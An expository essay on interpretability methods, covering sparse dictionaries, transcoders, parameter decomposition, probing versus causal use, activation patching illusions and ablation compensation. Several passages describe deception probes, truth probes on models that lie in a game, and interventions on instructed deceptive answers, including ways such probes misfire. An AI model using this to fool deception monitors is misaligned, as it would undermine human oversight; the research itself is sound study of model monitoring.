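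With three colours and three shapes, the activations are a little more informative, because six directions are enough to build all nine combinations. A method that also penalised dictionary length could therefore favour separate latents for colour and shape. Sharkey and colleagues mention description length as a possible replacement for sparsity. But a shorter description of the activations is not always a better description of the network. If the next layer contained nine neurons, one for each combination, the longer dictionary would match the computation more closely, so choosing between the dictionaries requires examining the later layers.

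### Training on the output

A direct way to bring in the later layers is to judge the dictionary by the network's output, as Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024. During training, the reconstruction *ĥ* replaces *h*, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the loss compares the resulting predictions with the original ones:

*D*_KL(*p*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*ĥ*)) + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

Here *p*(*h*) is the network's probability distribution over the next token. This objective no longer favors a latent for the idle gender neuron, because the latent would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. A weak property that the next layer amplifies will get a latent if losing the property would change the output enough.

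The coloured shapes are still a problem because both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, which leaves the output unchanged, and the penalty again favours the combinations. Training on the output helps select the information that matters to the network, but it doesn't determine how to divide that information into features. It also allows a new kind of error, because an inaccurate *ĥ* might produce the right prediction by a different route through the later layers. Researchers can reduce this risk by also penalising changes in later activations. The method still assumes that a sparse sum of directions is the right form of description, and it can only detect uses that occur in the training texts.

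### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. Instead of rebuilding an activation, it takes the input *x* of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

‖MLP(*x*) − *T*(*x*)‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

*T*(*x*) is the transcoder's output. Each latent now describes a step in a computation. Its encoder row determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the output. A property that doesn't affect the MLP's output gets no latent, unless it correlates with something that does.

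Since 2025, researchers have used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next token on a particular prompt. Barez and colleagues cite work by Ameisen and colleagues that uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. The method holds the attention patterns and the scaling of activations fixed at the values they had on the prompt. Along the paths that remain between two latents, every step is then linear, so the influence of one on the other is easy to calculate. For the path through the residual stream alone, latent *i* contributes

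*z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

to the input of latent *j*, where *e*ⱼ is the encoder row of *j*. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens, and the edges are these contributions. Further nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. For "The key next to the cabinets", such a graph might show a latent for singular subjects that raises the score of "is".

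Latents in an attribution graph are much like variables in an algorithm, since each has a rule that sets its value and an effect on later steps. But the graph describes a model in which transcoders have replaced the MLPs, and the original model may compute the same outputs differently. For example, a transcoder trained on a network that does modular addition could match the MLP's output without having anything like the phase-shifted neurons that Yip and colleagues found. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat the edges as a way to select candidates, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the original model.

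Transcoders can also learn a single latent for a combination of properties. If an MLP adds one unit vector to its output for blue and another, at right angles, for square, the transcoder's target for a blue square has length √2. The sparsity penalty is again 2 for separate latents and about 1.41 for a combined one. A transcoder also accounts only for how a single MLP uses properties, so it can include one that the MLP computes but no later component uses.

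### Decomposing the weights

Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionaries describe what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves, which consist largely of weights. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that researchers have developed since 2025, applies the idea of sparsity to the weights instead. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of parts:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

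Each part should be simple. In one version, stochastic parameter decomposition, each part reads from one direction and writes to one. As few parts as possible should be necessary on any one input, and switching off the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly, should barely change the output.

Two small networks can have the same activations for coloured shapes but process them differently. In the first, a linear next layer writes a separate output direction for each colour and each shape. In the second, the next layer has nine ReLU neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. The neuron for blue squares computes ReLU(*c*·*h* + *s*·*h* − 1), where *h* is the activation vector and *c* and *s* are the directions for blue and square. Its output is 1 for a blue square and zero for everything else. An SAE trained on the activations learns the same dictionary for both networks, even though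 the next layer's weights differ.

In the network with nine neurons, each neuron's weights can form one part of the decomposition. When the input is a blue square, only the part for that combination is necessary, because the other neurons stay at zero whether or not their weights are present. The decomposition therefore finds nine combinations, which is correct for this network.

The linear network has no such solution, because none of its parts can be specific to one combination of colour and shape. The activations for a blue square and a red circle have the same sum as those for a blue circle and a red square, since both sums contain blue, red, square and circle once each. If a part contributes nothing on the other three combinations, then because it is linear, it must also contribute nothing on blue squares. The sparsest decomposition has one part for each colour and one for each shape,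 and each input needs two of them.

The argument assumes a single linear layer with perfectly clean activations, and real networks meet neither condition. Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights and that only a few are at work on any input. Its results depend on how it measures simplicity. For example, a mechanism that rotates a point around a circle, as in modular addition, needs at least two directions, so a method whose parts each read only one direction will split it. Researchers still have to label each part, using the inputs on which it is necessary and what it writes.

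## Does a property count as represented if a probe can read it?

Under the broadest conception of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, a layer represents subject number if a probe can read it from that layer. Under the narrowest, the network must also use the information, which a probe can't show. This dispute is partly about words, but people usually train probes to find out how a network works, so it matters what a probe's accuracy is evidence of.

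### The case for decodability

Probing takes little compute and changes nothing inside the network, so it doesn't risk damaging other properties or producing activations that the later layers have never received.

There is also reason to expect later layers to have access to whatever a linear probe can read. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and so does a neuron before it applies its nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues call a property with its own direction "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can respond to it in a single step. If a probe can read the subject's number, a neuron with the same weights could too, and training would tend to favor those weights if they help predict the next word.

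*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats decodability as a matter of degree that depends on how much data and how complex a decoder it takes to extract the information. A very flexible probe better tests whether information is present at all, while a linear probe tests whether it is easy to read.

Some readable directions can be found without training a probe. Saurez and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's activation for a word such as "France" with its activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5 per cent of the model's attention heads, country names were on average more similar to descriptions of their own country than to descriptions of other countries. The figure for emotions was 89.6 per cent. Unlike an ordinary probe, a direction found this way can't have picked up its labels from a training set.

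### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what it has learned as well as what the network encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. In the real task, a probe assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word of an English text, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

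A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. The hidden-layer probe could have done well on the real task mostly by memorising words.

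Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to identify words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random label never changes, so the best model for the control task just memorises each word's label. The objection seems right, and it means that selectivity guards against memorisation, but a highly selective probe can still read the wrong property.

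### Probes that read something else

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, an inductive or an abductive problem (one that asks for the best explanation of some observations). They used 250 problems of each kind, and each kind came from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right every time. A probe for the source benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels coincide. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and layout, and one offers two answer choices while the others offer four.

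Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format. They subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, and the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. This result can't support their conclusion, because subtracting what the source predicts would also have removed any linear trace of the kind of reasoning. These data can't separate the two explanations, so the probe's earlier perfect score doesn't show that it had detected the kind of reasoning. Steering gave some independent evidence for the authors' conclusion, since pushing activations from one kind of problem towards another had no significantly greater effect than pushing them in random directions (*p* = 0.286).

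Probes for truth have a similar problem. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on truthful answers could have learned either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game where the model sometimes lies. In the middle layers they still read the correct answer, but in later layers their readings were inverted. Someone who saw only the late readings might think the model had lost track of the truth. When labelled examples exist, the paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive contexts.

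Deception probes also react to text that merely looks deceptive. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing probes on honest prompts that called for sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in an open game, or an actor's recital of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged deception where there was none.

In principle, better data can fix all these cases by including inputs that have one property but not the other. But no choice of inputs can show that the network uses what the probe reads.

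### Amnesic probing

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see whether the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative null space projection to delete the directions from which linear probes could read a property, then ran BERT's word prediction on the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

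| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

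Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it damaged the model's performance. For example, probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no damage.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the last. The result also depends on the task. BERT scored 94 per cent in this experiment because the words it was predicting were visible in its input. When they hid those words, removing information about phrase ends lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase ends.

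The results for grammar needed rechecking because the removal method was so destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the original method reduced word-prediction accuracy to 14.6 per cent, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.9. The method had deleted 765 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, so hardly anything was left. A more precise method, which deletes one direction per class, reduced accuracy to 65.4 per cent, while its random control stayed at 93.9. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, though much less than the first figures suggested. Phrase boundaries were not among the three properties, but Elazar and colleagues had deleted only 36 and 22 directions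 for them, so the same problem is less likely there.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies a task for which the correct method is known in advance. The models continue strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", and to close a bracket correctly they must find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could partly read how many brackets were open (its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number), but deleting the probe's direction did not reduce accuracy. Stopping the second layer's attention from reading the relevant opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random position reduced it by 0.014.

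Even here, "decodable but unused" is too simple. Attention selects which positions to read by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. When Sharma and colleagues deleted probe directions from those vectors, attention to the relevant bracket fell by 0.78 or more. The network may therefore need the information when attention selects a bracket, but not elsewhere.

How easily a probe can read a property and how much that property influences the output also diverge during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracked both in Pythia-1B, measuring influence by how sensitive the training loss was to the directions that a probe reads. Parts of speech became easy to read and stayed that way, but the loss's sensitivity to their directions peaked early and then declined, though not to zero.

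### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi and colleagues organise such findings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests.

**Association.** Researchers record the activation *h* at some layer for many prompts, along with whether the model refused (*y* = 1) or complied (*y* = 0). If knowing *h* changes the probability of refusal, so that *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*), then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects *h* and also leads to refusal by a separate route.

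In an intervention, researchers replace an activation *h* with a chosen value *h̃* and compare *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with *p*(*y*). The "do" means that they set the value rather than observed it. If refusals become more common, changing this activation affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would defeat new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

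Suppose a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt. The **counterfactual** question is which change to *h* would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim about that run only, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

In a neural network, anyone can rerun the same prompt with a different activation, which is enough to reach the top rung if the question is about a particular list of numbers. But to find out whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful, someone must first decide what else in the activation should stay the same. This is the difficulty behind Harding's control condition.

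In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that about half could be read as going beyond that evidence. This result depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they count as causal. On the broad conception of representation, "this layer encodes refusal" means only that refusal can be decoded from the layer, which is a modest claim and probably true. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be a convention of the field.

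### A network that counts

In the mismatches so far, a probe could read information that had little or no effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in one network. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per image, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. It computes its answer from an extra token called CLS.

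Huang and Chang paired an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy that lacked B, so the correct counts were 2 and 1. They then copied A's activation from the run with two objects into the run with one, one layer at a time. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. Copying in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. In the final layers, the swap had no effect.

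Linear probes for the number of objects showed almost the opposite pattern. On the object tokens, they had low accuracy in the early layers, improved gradually through the middle layers, and exceeded 90 per cent only in the final layers, where swapping those tokens no longer affected the answer. On the CLS token, they reached 90 per cent by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

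The architecture explains part of this. The model computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so nothing in the object tokens can matter after the last layer's attention has run. Probe accuracy also doesn't show where interventions have the most effect in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). A probe on the full activations of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, succeeds at every layer, but the effect of interventions peaks at layer 5.

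The middle layers are more surprising because tokens there could change the answer even though they seemed to hold little information about the count. In further swaps, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into a run where the rectangle was alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token may encode something like "there are other objects", which affects the answer without specifying it. The probes could easily miss this because they had to distinguish ten exact counts with only about 750 training images. A probe for a cruder property might have succeeded.

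Weak decodability can thus mean that the researcher chose the wrong property or that the probe was too simple for the format. In Saurez and colleagues' network, an MLP solved modular division, while a linear probe on the same activations mostly failed. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images in one network, and they call their account of how the count moves between tokens preliminary.

### Taking a probe apart

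A probe's direction can also affect behaviour even when some parts of it matter more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. Their probe, a single direction *w* in layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Deleting *w* changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of statements, so *w* does influence the output.

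They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to split the direction into parts. The probe's reading is roughly the sum of *z*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ), where *z*ᵢ is the strength of latent *i* and *d*ᵢ is its direction. They ranked the latents by the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how well each one aligns with the probe, and again by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

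Deleting 16 shared latents, which ranked high on both lists, changed 13.0 per cent of the answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0 per cent for 16 random latents. Deleting 54 shared latents changed 26.9 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed. Deleting shared latents then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for probe-only latents and 1.0 per cent for random ones.

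The probe-only latents are therefore not inert. A further comparison, averaged over five runs with 16 latents in each set, complicates the paper's title as well:

| How the latents were chosen | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
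| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Alignment is a poor measure of what a probe relies on, because even a well-aligned latent adds nothing to the reading if it is never active. The first row takes activity into account, and its latents changed the most answers. So in this model, the latents that matter most to the probe also matter a great deal to the output. The experiment is evidence against inferring use from a probe's weights alone, but much weaker evidence against the probe itself.

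It also doesn't show that the shared latents implement deception. In a run on 800 statements, deleting them made the model more inclined to answer "False" but not more honest. The deletion changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. All these figures come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

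### What a successful probe establishes

A successful probe shows that the activation contains enough information, in a form the probe can extract, to predict the labels on data like the test data. That is enough for some purposes, such as flagging deceptive answers, where the probe only has to flag the right answers, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. But the probe may fail in new situations if it relies on something that is only correlated with deception.

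If a feature is defined as a property that the network uses, a decodable property is only a candidate. Data in which the property varies independently of its correlates can show which one the probe reads. Interventions can then test whether the network uses the property, though they can fail in their own ways. The network may also use a property at a layer where a probe fails to read it. Researchers who intervened only where probes score well would have skipped the middle-layer object tokens in the counting network, even though intervening on those tokens could change the network's answer.

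## Does a successful intervention show that the network uses the property?

Researchers who want stronger evidence than a probe usually use patching. If the output changes as it would if the property had changed, they conclude that the network uses the property and that the patched part of the activation encodes it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong even when the output changes exactly as expected.

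### A patch that works through an idle unit

Their example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output *y*:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)  and  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output is always *x*. The first unit tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output.

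Patching from an input *x*′ along a direction *v* of length one replaces *h* with *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*. Suppose *x* is 1 and *x*′ is 5, so the hidden values *h* and *h*′ are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose also that *v* is (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the axes of the first two units. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along *v*, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to *h*.

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
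|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Halfway between first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

For any *x* and *x*′, the last patch gives ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), and the output is *x*′. Patching the third unit gives the same output, but neither of the units changed here carries *x* to the output in a normal run. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. Distributed alignment search looks for directions whose patches produce the right output, and this mixture meets that criterion as well as the third unit does.

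### Name order and facts in GPT-2

An MLP in a language model has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes to the neurons' activations along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect any later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in indirect object identification. In this task, one of two names is repeated and the model should answer with the other, as in the prompt about Juana and Kristi. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads, called name movers, use this signal to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups and appears to contribute almost nothing.

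Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead in the model's scores. A reduction of 100 per cent eliminates the lead, and a larger one reverses it.

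| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

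(In the residual stream, no direction is invisible to every later component, so "disconnected" there means invisible to the three main name movers.)

Replacing only the component of the MLP activation along this direction has a large effect, but replacing the whole activation does not have the expected effect. Leaving out the part of the direction that does not affect later layers also removes most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Finding such a direction is therefore very weak evidence of what the MLP learned.

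They found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. Patching one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

This may explain why a fact can be edited in layers that don't seem to store it. Hase and colleagues had found this with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP's output weights so that the model gives a new answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction. They also showed that, without its disconnected part, this intervention achieves less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. So a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

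They expect the problem to be common, because it needs only an idle MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard the cases Makelov et al. describe as discoveries about distributed representations. Inputs make activations vary along many directions, and these can include directions that have no effect on the next layer. They agree that the pattern will be common in MLPs, but they regard it as a simple fact about the geometry of representations that a good method should be able to find.

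Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts that patching the third unit is right. But changes that leave 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ the same, such as one along (0, −1, 2), don't affect the output. Removing all such changes from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this shorter vector from *x*′ = 5 into *x* = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so by that standard the third unit is an illusion too.

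This calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it removes the discrepancy. Their broader criticism still holds, because the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test. Once we remove its disconnected part, what remains points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2), so patching along it also gives 5. The test can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network whose output is a single number. It is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which outputs 768 numbers.

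Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on Alpaca, interchange intervention accuracy was around 85 per cent even in demanding tests. They also distrust the measure based on the correct name's lead over the other name. If a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead shrinks by about half without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

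For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to fit the algorithm "give the other prompt's answer", which is unrelated to how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. Makelov and colleagues also cite a difference in how activations are distributed along two directions, but Wu and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational.

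These objections weaken the factual recall results more than the algebra. A direction that works for one pair of facts shows that a dormant pathway is available, but not that a properly trained search would have found it. In the name experiment, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the low rate of flipped answers there would have made most researchers suspicious. But a low rate is not a reliable warning sign, since patching only one component would also flip few answers if several components shared a real signal.

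### What the two sides disagree about

They agree on where GPT-2 Small represents name order. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4 per cent in the MLP's activations. They traced most of the signal to layer 8's attention, as Wang and colleagues had.

The disagreement is about what it takes for a direction to be part of the explanation. If we rotate the first two units of the small network by 45 degrees, the two new units contribute *x* and −*x* to the output, and the third still contributes *x*:

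*y* = *x* − *x* + *x*

In these coordinates, the suspect direction is an ordinary unit that carries *x* to the output, and another unit cancels it. Wu and colleagues see this as a case where several abstractions fit one network, and causal abstraction alone gives no reason to prefer one.

Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in the small network, because they depend on the choice of coordinates. They think a language model is different, because making the MLP direction look like the main route there would require mixing coordinates across the MLP and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs. They also find it unlikely that so many MLPs contain two strong signals that almost exactly cancel, especially since random weights give the same result. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and Makelov and colleagues admit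 that nobody has a good definition of the true mechanistic explanation.

If "used" means that the information affects the output through the network's own computation, Makelov and colleagues' description fits better. In normal runs the contributions *x* and −*x* always change together and cancel, so no change in the input reaches the output through the first two units. Only an intervention can separate them. But a researcher who made the mistake they warn about, and trusted the bad patch, would still be right that the small network uses *x* and that GPT-2 uses name order. The researcher would only be wrong about where in the network that information is carried. A mistake about the property itself requires something like the parasite features of Sutter, Yao and colleagues, whose patches made it look as if a model chose verbs by the subject's gender.

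### A subspace for the answer, not the truth

Researchers can also find the part of a network that carries a representation but misidentify what it represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, applied distributed alignment search to three language models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. The search found a subspace that seemed to encode arithmetic truth, since intervening on it could correct the models' wrong judgements.

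On new statements, however, a probe for whether the statement was true performed at chance, while a probe for what the model would answer was perfectly accurate. The subspace therefore encoded the model's answer.

An intervention could miss the difference between a subspace that encodes truth and one that encodes only the answer the model is about to give. Suppose a model wrongly accepts "17 + 25 = 43". A researcher copies in the subspace's activations from a statement that the model rejects, and the model now rejects this one too. Either kind of subspace should produce that result. The probes could separate the two, presumably because the models' answers on the new statements were right only about half the time. If the answers had usually been right, a probe for truth could have beaten chance just by detecting the model's answer.

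When the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, they corrected their mistakes without using the subspace. This makes it even less plausible that the subspace is where they compute whether a sum is right.

The intervention showed that the subspace influences the answer. It couldn't show whether the subspace represents truth or the answer, because the result would be the same either way. A probe provided evidence about what the subspace represents, although probes are weaker evidence about what the network uses. The axis for subject number in Schiffman's models raises the same question, since it may encode the upcoming verb instead.

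### Changing one property and nothing else

Harding's ablate and control conditions require an intervention to change the intended property and leave others unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) score how well an intervention meets these two requirements, and call the scores completeness and selectivity.

Both scores rely on separate "validation" probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. Suppose an intervention is supposed to change a subject from singular to plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention is supposed to remove grammatical number altogether, the ideal result is 0.5 for each value, and completeness is

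1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|

where *p* is the probability of "plural". A probe that still gives 0.9 then means a completeness of only 0.2. Selectivity is 1 if the probes for other properties give the same probabilities as before, and falls towards zero as they change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for disturbing nothing.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", in which it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the subject's number, and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". A preprint of the paper gives these scores for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

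| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the number, using linear probes (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Flip the number, using a nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Remove the number (iterative null space projection) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove the number (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both scores, and making an intervention stronger eventually damaged the other property. The published version also reports this trade-off for every method, and finds that more complete and reliable interventions change the model's behaviour more. The preprint found linear methods more reliable than nonlinear ones for flipping a property in the last layers, but the published version finds nonlinear methods more reliable almost everywhere, so I would put little weight on that ranking.

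AlterRep, which flips a property, and iterative null space projection, which removes it, use the same linear probes, so the gap between their results is striking. After removal, the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 83 per cent on average. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal may be the wrong goal. A singular subject has a plural counterpart, "boys" for "boy", but no English sentence has a subject with no number, so nobody knows what the activation should look like after removal. The validation probes had not been trained on such activations either, which may make the removal methods look worse than they are. Either way, if trying to remove a property with these methods leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have the property. The selectivity scores are also limited because they cover only one other property.

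A high score doesn't prove that the network uses the property either. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) intervene without a probe to guide them. To flip a subject from singular to plural, they move the activation in whatever direction most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". In the final layer, that direction is just the difference between the output weights of the two words. The method was more reliable than earlier ones in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. But moving the activation this way would favour "are" in any model, even one that chose its verbs at random, so the method is a poor way to find out what the model bases its choice on, although it controls the verb well.

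### When other components compensate

Ablation often produces false negatives, in which the output barely changes even though the network was using the deleted part.

Suppose that, for positive *x*, one unit computes *a* = *x*, another computes *b* = ReLU(*x* − *a*), and the output is *a* + *b*. Normally *b* is zero, so the output equals *a*. Deleting *a* makes *b* equal to *x*, so the output stays the same. Deleting *b* alone also changes nothing. Only deleting both shows that the output depends on them.

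GPT-2 Small behaves somewhat like this when it identifies indirect objects. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that deleting the three main name-mover heads changes the correct name's original lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

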